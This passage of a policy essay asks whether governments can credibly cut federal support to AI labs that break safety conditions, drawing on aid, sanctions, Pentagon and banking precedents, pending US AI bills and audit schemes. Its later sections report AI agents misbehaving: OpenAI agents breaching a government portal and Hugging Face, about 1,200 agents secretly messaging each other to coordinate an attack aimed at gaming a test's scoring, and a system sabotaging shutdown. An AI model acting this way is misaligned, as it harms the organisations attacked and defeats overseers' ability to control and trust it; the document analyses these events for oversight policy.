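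In May 2005, two months after the suspension ended, Boeing and Lockheed announced they would merge their government launch businesses. The joint company, United Launch Alliance, began work in December 2006 and had almost no competition for large military launches until the Air Force certified SpaceX in 2015. A similar suspension in those years would have left the Air Force with almost no other supplier. Several American labs can now replace one another, but a merger between two of the leaders would make it harder for the government to punish them.

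### Beijing and its internet companies

China has punished some of its most successful technology companies during its rivalry with the United States. In November 2020 regulators stopped a share sale worth more than $34 billion by Ant Group, a payments company linked to the online retailer Alibaba, two days before trading was due to begin. Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised financial regulators the month before. In April 2021 the competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion), or 4% of its 2019 sales in China.

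The ride-hailing company Didi raised $4.4 billion in New York at the end of June 2021. Within days the Chinese authorities began a security review and ordered app stores to remove its app. They appear to have feared that Didi's data on Chinese roads and passengers could reach the American government. The rivalry therefore gave them a reason to punish Didi, just as fear of foreign military use led Washington to block Anthropic's models in June 2026.

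The companies' losses went far beyond the fines. Alibaba's shares lost about four-fifths of their value between October 2020 and October 2022, or several hundred billion dollars. The campaign explains only part of the fall, because pandemic lockdowns, rising interest rates and the risk that American exchanges would expel Chinese companies also pushed the price down. But investors had good reason to worry about what officials would do next, since Beijing had never published the conditions for ending the campaign.

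The campaign eased when the economy weakened. In April 2022, with Shanghai locked down, the Communist Party's leaders promised to support the "healthy development" of internet platforms. Regulators let Didi back into app stores in January 2023, and a fine of about $1 billion for Ant that July largely ended the campaign. In February 2025 Xi Jinping met business leaders including Jack Ma. Officials stopped imposing penalties because of the economic damage, but by then they had also got much of what they wanted, including large donations to social causes from Alibaba and the internet company Tencent.

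In its rivalry with America, Beijing needed chips and advanced manufacturing more than shopping, games and taxi rides, so officials could be tough on these firms without seeming to give up much. AI matters more to Beijing, which treats it as a strategic priority. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, was also at Xi's meeting.

Beijing has been gentler with AI companies so far. Its draft rules of April 2023 would have required generative AI providers to ensure that their training data were true and accurate. The final rules, three months later, required only that providers take effective measures to improve the data, and exempted systems not offered to the Chinese public. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that China's AI rules give the public little protection and mainly signal support for the industry, and warns that such leniency could lead to accidents.

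The change in the rules is only weak evidence that rivalry made Beijing lenient, because no developer could have met the stricter version. Officials also kept strong power over AI companies, which must register a chatbot with the regulator before offering it to the Chinese public. But the registration review pays close attention to political content, so a Chinese lab has good reason to expect punishment for breaking censorship rules and less reason to expect it for skipping a safety test.

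The platform campaign therefore suggests that Beijing is more willing than Washington to hurt its own companies, but it doesn't show that Beijing would do so for safety. Chinese firms also have less protection from the courts. Anthropic got a judge to block most of the Pentagon's measures within a month, whereas Ant and Didi had no realistic prospect of doing the same. This makes Beijing's threats easier to carry out, but also harder for a lab to avoid by behaving well if officials can punish criticism as easily as carelessness.

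### How labs differ

Aid recipients depend on their donors much more than labs depend on Washington. Stone put the average African country's aid at over 10% of its national income. At that level, a country whose aid fell by 23%, as Malawi's did, would lose about 2.3% of its income. Anthropic's Pentagon award was worth at most 0.7% of its annual sales in early 2026, and a company can replace a customer more easily than a poor country can replace a donor. Banda gave way partly because aid paid for the favours that kept him in power, whereas few lab managers owe their jobs to a government contract.

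In another way, officials have more leverage over labs than donors had over their clients. A Cold War ally could change sides, and fear of this was a large part of the donor's problem. An American lab can't realistically move to China, because it would lose its American staff, chips and investors. Officials who withhold support risk losing some of the lab's help, but they need not fear that it will start helping China.

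Foreign aid is also unusually easy to stop, because the donor gets little in direct return. *Using the Carrot as the Stick*, a study of sanctions, argues that cutting aid almost always harms the sender less than cutting trade or investment. A government contract with a lab is closer to trade, since the agency loses a tool it uses every day when the contract ends. If donors gave way so often over aid, agencies might do so more often over contracts. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic is a counterexample, but on the day of Trump's order OpenAI agreed to replace Claude on classified systems.

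When the IMF stops paying a poor government, the whole economy may suffer, so donors' fear of doing lasting damage is sometimes reasonable. Losing federal contracts does far less damage to a lab because it has private income. That makes the threat easier to carry out, but it also makes it easier for the lab to refuse the government's demands. Officials can hurt the lab more by interfering with its private sales, as Commerce did in June, but the longer they do that, the more they weaken the company they want to keep ahead of China.

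## Could a trigger written into law make the threat believable?

A law could make the threat to withdraw support more believable by ending the support automatically when a lab breaks a condition. Most laws of this kind include a power to override the penalty, and the threat is weak if that power is easy to use. American officials have usually avoided enforcing such laws when the target was hard to replace.

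A statutory trigger is a rule in law that imposes a set consequence when a defined event occurs, without a new decision by officials. Suppose Congress decided in 2027 that any lab that hid a security breach would get no new federal contracts for six months. Members voting on the rule wouldn't know which lab would break it first, but they could take into account the violations it would prevent. Officials who decide after a violation ignore that benefit, as Kydland and Prescott showed.

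In the worked example, officials who impose a six-month cut on a hard-to-replace lab give up 48 units and gain 25. A trigger doesn't change those figures, so they would still prefer to spare the lab, but they would now have to use the override to do it. They would use it only if they lost less than 23 units by doing so. A president would probably use the override if he only had to sign a form, but he might decide that sparing the lab isn't worth the effort if he had to win a public vote in Congress.

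### Pakistan's bomb

In April 1979 the United States cut off aid to Pakistan under a law against helping countries that imported uranium-enrichment technology. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, and Pakistan became the main route for arming the Afghan resistance. In 1981 Congress let the president waive the law, and aid resumed.

Congress tried again in 1984, when a Senate committee backed a condition that would have ended aid unless the president certified that Pakistan neither had a bomb nor was developing one. The Reagan administration objected, and in 1985 Congress passed a weaker version named after Senator Larry Pressler. Each year the president had to certify that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device and that American aid would significantly reduce the risk that it would get one. Without the certificate, aid and arms sales would stop.

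Ronald Reagan and then George H. W. Bush certified every year through 1989 that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear bomb, while evidence of its weapons programme kept growing. The word "possess" made this easier, because a country that has made the parts of a bomb without assembling them arguably doesn't possess one. In October 1990 Bush declined to certify. Pakistan lost more than $550 million in aid planned for the next year, and Washington held back 28 F-16 fighters that Pakistan had been paying for.

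Soviet troops had finished leaving Afghanistan in February 1989, so Bush needed Pakistan much less than Reagan had. But he certified once more after they left, and by 1990 American intelligence agencies had stronger evidence that Pakistan had made the core of a bomb. It is unclear from the timing which change mattered more, but the law never forced a president to act while Pakistan was essential to the war.

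The penalty was much harder to lift than it had been to avoid. The amendment gave the president no power to waive the penalty, so aid stayed largely frozen until Congress relaxed the terms in 1995. Pakistan still tested nuclear weapons in 1998. George W. Bush lifted the sanctions on 22 September 2001, when America needed Pakistan for another war in Afghanistan, using a waiver power that Congress had since created.

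A yearly certificate of good conduct for an AI lab would have the same weakness. The official who signs it would also want the lab's help, and each signature would make the next one look routine. The strict terms for restoring aid probably gave presidents another reason to certify, since they knew they couldn't easily reverse a penalty.

### Weapons that cost too much

Under the Nunn–McCurdy law of 1982, a weapons programme is in critical breach if its cost per unit rises at least 25% above the current estimate or 50% above the original one. Since 2009 the Pentagon has had to end a programme after a critical breach unless the defence secretary certifies within 60 days that it is essential to national security, that no cheaper alternative would do, that the new estimate is reasonable, that the programme matters more than those that will lose money to pay for it, and that its managers can control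 costs.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reported in 2011 that 47 programmes had breached the limits 74 times since 1997, though not all the breaches were critical. The Pentagon has ended only a handful of programmes after a critical breach, including a Navy missile-defence system in 2001 and an Army reconnaissance helicopter in 2008.

The Sentinel missile shows how the certificate works for a programme officials consider essential. Sentinel is meant to replace the Minuteman III, the Air Force's silo-based nuclear missile. In January 2024 the Air Force told Congress that the cost per missile had risen by at least 37%. In July the Pentagon put the programme's total cost at about $141 billion, 81% above the 2020 estimate, but certified it anyway. Northrop Grumman had been the only bidder after Boeing withdrew in 2019, so cancelling would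 have meant starting again without an obvious second supplier.

The law still has some effect. The Pentagon had to withdraw Sentinel's approval to proceed with full development and restructure the programme, which delayed it by several years. Managers dislike such setbacks, and some probably control costs better to avoid them. But a contractor building an essential weapon has little reason to fear the cancellation that the law presumes.

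### Failing banks

Congress passed a much stricter trigger in 1991, after regulators had let insolvent savings banks stay open through the 1980s, hoping they would recover. The clean-up cost taxpayers more than $120 billion. The new rules, known as prompt corrective action, depend on a bank's capital, which is what its owners would have left after it paid its debts. A bank with $100 billion of assets and $97 billion of debts has $3 billion of capital, or 3% of its assets.

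Regulators have to do more as a bank's capital falls. An undercapitalised bank must submit a plan to raise capital, generally within 45 days, and regulators must limit its growth and stop it paying dividends that would leave it short of capital. Once tangible capital falls to 2% of assets or less, regulators have 90 days to put the bank into receivership or conservatorship, where an outside official takes it over. They can choose another course only if they document why it would work better, and the law limits how long they can extend the deadline.

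Raj Aggarwal and Kevin Jacques found that American banks increased their capital ratios as these rules came in, without taking on more credit risk to compensate. This is good evidence that a trigger can change behaviour before it is activated, although bank profits were also recovering in those years and other capital rules were tightening.

Regulators also carried out the threat, closing about 500 banks between 2008 and 2014, most of them small and easy to replace. For large banks they relied on an exception to a related 1991 rule, which requires the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) to deal with a failed bank in the way that costs its insurance fund least. The exception applies if following the rule would seriously harm the economy or financial stability. Using it requires approval from two-thirds of the FDIC's board, two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board and the Treasury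 secretary, who must consult the president.

Regulators didn't use the exception until 2008, when they invoked it for Wachovia and then Citigroup. On Sunday 12 March 2023 they used it to protect every depositor at Silicon Valley Bank, which had failed two days earlier, and at Signature Bank, which failed that day. Three sets of officials had to agree, and they did so within a weekend because they all feared runs on other banks. An override that requires such broad agreement therefore restrains officials less in a general crisis.

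In 2008, Citigroup stayed open with government support and Wachovia was sold to Wells Fargo. When officials used the override for two banks in 2023, regulators closed both, the shareholders lost their money and senior managers lost their jobs. The law also required the FDIC to recover the cost of protecting uninsured depositors, about $16 billion, from other banks. The override therefore protected the two banks' customers but not their owners and managers. This is probably the most useful feature to copy for AI, where an override could let agencies keep using a lab's models while the lab is still penalized.

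### Closing bases by default

Another design lets a penalty take effect unless Congress acts to stop it. A 1977 law added hurdles to closing military bases, and the Pentagon closed no major base for the next decade because members of Congress fought for the jobs in their districts. Under a 1990 law, the Pentagon proposed a list of bases to close, an independent commission revised it, and the president had to accept or reject the whole list. If he accepted it, the closures went ahead unless Congress rejected the list within 45 days.

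Members of Congress couldn't remove individual bases from the list of proposed closures, and most had no local base on it, so they had little reason to vote against it. In 2005 the House voted 324 to 85 against rejecting the list. Congress let all five lists between 1988 and 2005 take effect, closing more than 100 major bases.

Bill Clinton still found a way round the 1995 list. He accepted the closure of large air bases in California and Texas, two states that mattered for his re-election, but arranged for private contractors to carry on their work there. Many in Congress accused him of politicising the process, and no further round took place until 2005. Congress has not authorised another since, though the Pentagon has asked for one. Lawmakers can stop a commission whose powers are temporary by not renewing them.

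A commission could publish a twice-yearly list of AI labs that had broken their conditions and the support each would lose. This might work well if the list named one lab, since members of Congress from other states would see little reason to object. If it named all the leading labs, Congress might reject it out of fear of China, just as officials in the "too many to fail" model rescue banks that fail together. The process would also take months, so it suits contract renewals and offers of federal land better than emergencies.

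| Law | How officials avoid the penalty | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Pressler Amendment | The president signs a yearly certificate | Certified through 1989, refused in 1990 |
| Nunn–McCurdy | The defence secretary certifies five findings | Most programmes continued |
| Bank rules of 1991 | Two boards and the Treasury secretary agree | Rarely used; Citigroup stayed open in 2008, but both banks closed in 2023 |
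| Base closures | The president rejects the list, or Congress does | Every list took effect |

The override was easiest to use under the first two laws, where the person who signed it also ran the policy that the penalty would damage. But the stakes also differed. Closing a base saves money, and most banks are replaceable. A leading lab seems more like Sentinel when no competitor is close, because it would be hard to replace.

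### What Congress is considering

None of the leading AI bills would make a lab's federal support depend on how safely it behaves. They rely on fines and orders to stop using a model. The nearest thing to such a condition is a bill that Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced in July. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would tie data centres' tax benefits to efficiency and sustainability standards, not AI safety.

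The most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July. Large developers would have to publish safety plans, undergo yearly audits and report serious incidents. Each violation could bring a fine of up to $1 million a day, which is about 13 minutes of OpenAI's sales at its third-quarter pace.

The commerce secretary could also suspend a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyber attack by a model without meaningful human oversight. The secretary "may" issue an order but never has to, so this power is not a trigger. The closest the bill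 comes to one is a rule for licensed outside assessors. Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that an assessor who finds such a risk must refer it to the secretary within 72 hours, but the secretary could still decide not to act.

The bill might even make it harder to withhold support. It would ban any other federal action that limits a developer's work on a model if officials take that action largely because the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. If the Energy Department stopped a lab from training on the department's supercomputers for that reason, the lab could argue in court that the department had bypassed the required procedure. A later law could avoid this by expressly referring to the ban or by withholding support on a different ground, such as a late report.

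The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would give similar powers to the Homeland Security Department. According to Lieu's announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), developers would have to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists events that would let the department act, including a system sabotaging a shutdown instruction and unintended conduct that causes 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage. Orders would have to be proportionate, so officials might first limit access or disable one ability. Defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day.

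Senate bills have made less progress. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported on 29 September that senators might not introduce a joint bill before the election. The same day, a Republican senator blocked Warner's bill for mandatory safety reviews by objecting, as any single senator can when a colleague tries to pass a bill without a recorded vote. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*, noted that two of Warner's less contentious bills, on health-care cyber security and customer service at the tax agency, passed.

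Democrats take over both houses in January, but they haven't agreed on a bill. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would let states keep stricter laws. Lau and colleagues report that her revision would also require audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement, and that Obernolte had not signed on. Lieu, now one of the House Democrats' leaders, wants his own bill passed before January and is drafting a separate one on testing and audits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). On 4 December AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported no clear consensus on which ideas would reach a final bill.

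A bill would also need Trump's signature or, if every Democrat voted for it, the votes of 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans to override his veto. There are some signs of Republican interest. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, hopes that the parties can find common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Conditions on support have a practical advantage because Congress funds federal contracts and computing every year, and it often attaches conditions to that money in bills that a president is reluctant to veto. But such a condition usually lapses with the budget, so a lab might wait for it to expire.

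### Choosing the event

A trigger works best if nobody can dispute whether the event happened, and a missed deadline is easy to establish. If a law required labs to report an intrusion within 15 days of it happening, OpenAI would have broken it in Australia. Its agent entered a government portal there in June, and the company told the government on 10 September, at least eight weeks late. If the 15 days started when the lab found out, a lab could avoid the deadline by not looking for intrusions.

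Warner told Reuters that a bill backed by Cruz and others concentrated too much on disclosure after an incident (*'I'm not a doomer'*). Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent checks on AI, similarly wants the FRONTIER Act to let officials make labs close safety gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. A missed audit could serve as an earlier trigger, because it happens before anyone gets hurt. But a lab can complete its audit on time and still ignore the findings, so the law would also need a deadline for fixing serious faults.

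A confirmed breach is the most important trigger and the hardest to define. The Kill Switch Act covers only systems offered to outside customers, and it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", meaning deliberate attempts to find a system's weaknesses. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face during an internal test of an unreleased model. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill might not have covered that breach. The FRONTIER Act's reporting rule probably would have, because it includes any "loss of control" of a frontier model and has no exception for tests.

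Who decides whether the event happened is a separate problem. If the agency that uses the lab's models has to confirm the breach, it can avoid the penalty by not confirming it, without using the override. An independent verifier could help with this.

### Choosing the support and the override

Officials can stop new contracts, renewals and time on federal supercomputers within days, and can restore them as quickly. Long land leases are a poor choice for a trigger because lenders would charge more to finance projects whose leases could end automatically. Help against hackers should continue even after a lab breaks the terms.

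This support is worth little to a rich lab, but a trigger can make even a small penalty enough to secure compliance. In the worked example, a lab complies if its expected loss, q·π·S, is more than its cost of complying, 10. Suppose contracts and computing time are worth only 20 to the lab. If half of breaches are detected and the lab thinks officials have a 36% chance of acting on those, it expects to lose 3.6 and doesn't comply. Now suppose the law penalises a missed deadline, which officials notice 90% of the time, and the lab thinks the penalty will then follow 80% of the time. It expects to lose 14.4 and complies. If the same law applied but only half of breaches were detected, the lab would expect to lose 8 and wouldn't comply.

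These figures (also invented) depend heavily on the override. The Pressler and Nunn–McCurdy records suggest that the department that benefits from the lab should not control it. For example, the law could require the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence to agree on any override and publish their reasons. It could also allow them only to postpone the penalty, say for 60 days. That would give agencies time to move work to other labs, as the Pentagon did when it phased out Claude.

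Congress also has to decide what happens when the 60 days run out. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can't cancel an executive decision without giving the president a chance to veto the cancellation. If the override stands until Congress rejects it, the president can veto the rejection, and his opponents need two-thirds of both houses to overturn that veto. If the override lapses until Congress approves it, the president has to find a majority in each house to spare the lab. The second version constrains the president far more, especially in the Senate, where 41 senators can block most bills unless the law sets up a quicker vote.

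The law should also set the terms for restoring support, because political pressure could otherwise end a suspension too early, as it did at the IMF. The Pressler Amendment had the opposite problem and kept a suspension in place too long. A better rule would restore support as soon as the lab had fixed the fault, and not before. The FRONTIER Act proposes this for its emergency orders, which would have to state the conditions for lifting them.

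### False alarms and moving targets

Triggers sometimes go off for the wrong reason. In 2010 the Navy's DDG-1000 destroyer breached the Nunn–McCurdy limits on cost growth mainly because the Navy had cut its order from ten ships to three, so each ship carried more of the design cost. For AI, suppose five labs each had four audits a year and all obeyed the rules. If 5% of audits wrongly found a breach, there would be about one false alarm a year. Each one would hurt an innocent lab and get officials used to overriding the penalty. Giving labs a short period to contest a finding would remove many of these mistakes.

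Companies and agencies also learn to avoid crossing legal thresholds. In May 2008 the savings bank IndyMac received $18 million from its parent company and, with its supervisor's permission, recorded the money as if it had arrived by the end of March. That kept IndyMac in the top capital category on paper, but it failed in July. The Pentagon used to avoid cost breaches by resetting the estimate against which costs were measured, until Congress added a comparison with the original estimate in 2006.

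A bank can also fail without crossing the line. The rules ignored most of the losses on Silicon Valley Bank's bonds, so it counted as well capitalised until depositors withdrew $42 billion in a day. A lab could likewise pass every listed test and still have a dangerous fault that no test covered. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who fears "a sort of false baseline of safety" if companies meet the government's minimum and stop there. This is a fair criticism of a trigger used as the only safeguard, but it is weaker against one that penalises hiding a breach, because that penalty wouldn't discourage labs from competing on safety.

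Definitions of AI go out of date faster than definitions of capital. The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the official in charge could raise that threshold but not lower it. The bill requires her to consider improvements in efficiency, but these are a reason to lower the threshold, because they let developers build an equally dangerous model with less computation. She would have to review the threshold only once every two years. If the length of tasks that AI models can complete kept doubling every four months, it would grow 64-fold between reviews.

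The Kill Switch Act has a different gap, as it might not cover a model when it is new and least understood. The Act applies only if training would cost over $100 million at cloud prices and the company earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. A new model might have no earnings from that year.

Congress could avoid some of this by basing the trigger on what happened. "An AI system entered another organisation's computers without permission" will mean the same in 2030 as it does now, however the developer trained the system. The law would then need a threshold only to decide which companies it covers, and Congress could cover any company with a large federal AI contract.

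### Limiting misuse

A fixed rule makes it harder for officials to punish a critic under the pretext of safety. Under such a rule, a judge could check whether a lab had missed a deadline, whereas the D.C. Circuit asked only whether Hegseth's conclusion about Anthropic was reasonable. But officials could still use the override to favour a friendly lab, for example by postponing every penalty for OpenAI and none for Anthropic. If officials published their reasons, other labs and Congress could see that pattern.

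The FRONTIER Act is a useful model for the other safeguards. Before suspending a model, the commerce secretary would have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the fault, unless the danger was too imminent to wait. The order would have to state its grounds and how the developer could get it lifted. Members of Congress had to ask for much of this information after the Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic. The developer could ask for a hearing, where the secretary would have to present evidence and justify the order.

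Under the bill, a provisional order could last up to 45 days, and during that time courts could hear challenges to it only on the grounds that the law itself or the secretary's authority was unconstitutional. June's order lasted 18 days, so a similar one could begin and end without a judge considering whether it was justified. A lab that believed officials were retaliating against it for criticism might have to wait for the final order to sue.

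Early court review would slow officials down in a real emergency, which is presumably why the sponsors limited it. That reason is much weaker for a rule that stops contracts after a missed deadline, because a judge could review the case in the second week without serious harm. Congress could let a lab sue at once but keep the penalty in force until the judge decided, so that suing would not delay it.

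## Could independent verifiers make the threat believable?

An independent verifier checks whether a lab has met stated conditions and is separate from both the lab and the officials who support it. It could make a breach harder to hide or dispute, but officials would still have to decide whether to withdraw support. No American body fully fits this description yet. Labs hire and pay most outside auditors, and the federal testing centre works for the commerce secretary.

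### What a verifier can settle

In the worked example, a verifier mainly raises q, the chance that someone detects a breach. If q rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the lab complies once it puts the chance of enforcement above about 11%, instead of 20%. But better detection has no effect if the lab's managers are certain that officials will never act.

A verifier may also make officials more willing to act, because they would have to defend ignoring a published finding. In the original case, officials come out 23 units ahead by sparing a hard-to-replace lab, so criticism would have to hurt them by more than 23 units to change their decision. They would face no such criticism if the finding stayed secret. Officials who would rather not act can also use a clean report to justify leniency, so a verifier that is too kind to labs may be worse than none.

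In June 2026 no neutral body existed to judge whether the flaw in Anthropic's Fable 5 was serious. Anthropic ran the tests that made it look minor, and the commerce secretary who blocked foreign access to the model also oversees CAISI, the federal testing centre. An outside team could probably have repeated Anthropic's comparison with other companies' models within days.

Independent verification would have settled only part of the dispute. Officials also worried that a Chinese group had gained access to Mythos, and an outsider could not have checked this without seeing the intelligence. A verifier also could not have decided whether a narrow flaw justified cutting off every foreign customer, which was a political judgment. Still, if a neutral team had confirmed Anthropic's results, the commerce secretary would have had to explain why he singled out one company, so careful labs have their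 own reason to want a verifier.

### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI accepted the idea of outside checks on 29 September 2026, when their executives signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and use. An internal team and an independent external auditor should each check that the monitoring works. A committee of independent directors should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

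Reuters reported that administration officials met the companies on 3 December and announced deadlines. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. They committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and each "will aim" to have its board committee review compliance by the same day. The auditors should therefore be hired a month before the standards are due, and any auditor that helps write the standards will later be checking its own work.

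The accord has no penalty for a company that misses these dates or ignores its auditor. According to Mondaq, the accord also sets no qualifications for auditors, no rules on their independence and no duty to publish what they find. The auditor's report goes to the company's directors, who do not have to pass it on to the government. The Energy Department could therefore extend a lab's time on federal supercomputers without knowing that the lab's own auditor had found a serious fault.

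Trump called the accord "morally binding", and according to its text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. The companies also plan to meet regularly to agree on safety standards. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), these meetings could raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

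### Federal testing before release

CAISI has more direct access to the models than an auditor who only reads documents. On 5 May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Developers may supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, so the testers can learn what a model could do for someone who bypassed them.

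But CAISI is part of the government that supports the labs. It renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST, its parent agency. The same secretary controls export permission and promotes American AI abroad. If a lab he wanted to protect did badly on a test, he could keep the result inside his department.

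The testing is also voluntary, even under the June executive order on advanced models, which may build on CAISI's work (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). A lab could decline a test it expected to fail, although officials would probably draw conclusions from the refusal. CAISI's advantage is that federal staff can hold security clearances, so in a case like June's they could examine both the model and the intelligence about who had gained access to it.

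### State laws

Under a law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028, but the state will not license auditors. Large developers are those that train the biggest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. California and New York have similar transparency rules but no audit requirement (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

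The lab chooses and pays its auditor. Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the final version, neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see whatever it reasonably needs, but the lab may require it to work on the premises and forbid it to take notes. The lab must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days.

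The auditor mainly checks whether the lab has written a safety framework covering the required topics and followed it, so a lab that promised little could pass easily. A bad report brings no automatic penalty, although the state's attorney general can sue over violations. The maximum penalty for a repeat violation is $3 million, about 40 minutes of OpenAI's sales at its third-quarter pace, so a large lab would probably worry more about the publicity.

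California passed two laws in September that regulate auditors but don't require labs to hire them. Under the first, SB 813, a state agency must write rules by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". It must also decide how to suspend or remove a verifier that has a conflict of interest, misstates its findings or neglects its own cybersecurity. According to the text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit would be relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm caused by AI, but would not decide the case. A lab might buy an audit to prepare for such a lawsuit.

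The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell the audits the law covers, and anyone can report an auditor's misconduct to the state. An auditor can't seek a job with a company while auditing it. Auditors who break the rules can lose their registration and be referred to the attorney general, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

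| Scheme | Who approves the verifier | Who pays | What follows a bad report | Timetable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Nobody | The lab | Directors should see that the lab fixes the problem | Auditors by 31 December 2026 |
| CAISI testing | The government does the testing | The government | Officials decide | Under way, voluntary |
| Illinois SB 315 | Nobody, though the law requires competence | The lab | Publication with redactions; the attorney general may sue | Audits from 2028 |
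| California SB 813 | A state agency | The lab, at market rates | The audit can be evidence in court | Rules by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | A state agency keeps a register | Auditors pay to register | No penalty for the lab | Register by January 2029 |

A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would license verifiers and make large developers hire them, according to DLA Piper (2026). Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed something similar in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). In their plan, governments would set the goals and license private regulators, and AI companies would have to hire one. The companies might all choose the most lenient regulator, so governments would have to check the regulators' results and take licences away.

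None of these schemes affects a lab's federal support. An agency could still use them, for example by renewing a contract only if a published Illinois audit had no serious findings. That is unlikely under the current administration, which strongly opposed such state laws.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in July, which led to the most thorough outside review of a lab's accident so far. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, learned during six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

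The researchers established that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. After reading the agents' raw reasoning, the researchers concluded that the agents attacked mainly to understand how an automated test would score them. They published on 26 August, four weeks after agreeing terms with OpenAI.

OpenAI at first gave the researchers a selection of about 285 records of agents' work and two days on site. When their draft reports said that the data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied about 1,200 records, some of which the researchers already had. So a verifier without legal powers can sometimes get better access by writing down what is missing, at least if the lab expects the public to read it.

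The limits of the review matter more for withholding support. OpenAI chose the dates the researchers could investigate, 26 June to 13 July. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and kept compromising OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The researchers could not question the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, a model OpenAI said it had also closed to its own staff. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its planned repairs.

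The reviewers also did not establish when OpenAI first knew that its agents were misbehaving, as MeriTalk points out. If a law cut off support for late reporting, the penalty could depend on that date. A review can therefore explain an accident in detail without showing whether the lab broke a condition of its support.

The records were so long that the researchers left most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also taken part in the attack. The agents made mistakes, and METR could not rule out that they had misled the researchers. People could have done the job better, but not in the time available. METR also wants independent investigators to trace such behaviour to its causes in training. A full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder, while June's export order lasted 18 days.

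Brundage and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing*. The lowest is a time-limited review, and the highest is continuous checking designed to work even if the lab tries to deceive its auditors. A visit like METR's belongs near the lower end. Officials could ask for more assurance as the support becomes more valuable, since a lab with a classified contract can do more damage by hiding a fault than one that sells a chatbot to a parks department.

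METR's findings added to the political pressure on OpenAI, though the company seems to have kept its federal support. In September, Senator Josh Hawley cited the findings in a letter to the company, asking why the outside researchers had such limited access and demanding the agreements that governed their work.

### When the lab pays

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there with a high potential to pollute had to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year trial run with the state regulator and 473 plants. About half the plants kept hiring their own auditors. For the rest, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements.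 In the second year, it also paid auditors more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for airborne particles, but repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant that was actually over the limit. The plants also cut their pollution, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest ones.

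Something similar at AI labs would make a large difference in the worked example. Suppose a lab's auditor notices 90% of breaches but reports only about one in eight of them, as the old Gujarat auditors did. The lab would comply only if it thought the chance of enforcement was above about 93%. If the auditor became 80% less likely to hide a breach, that threshold would fall to about 13%.

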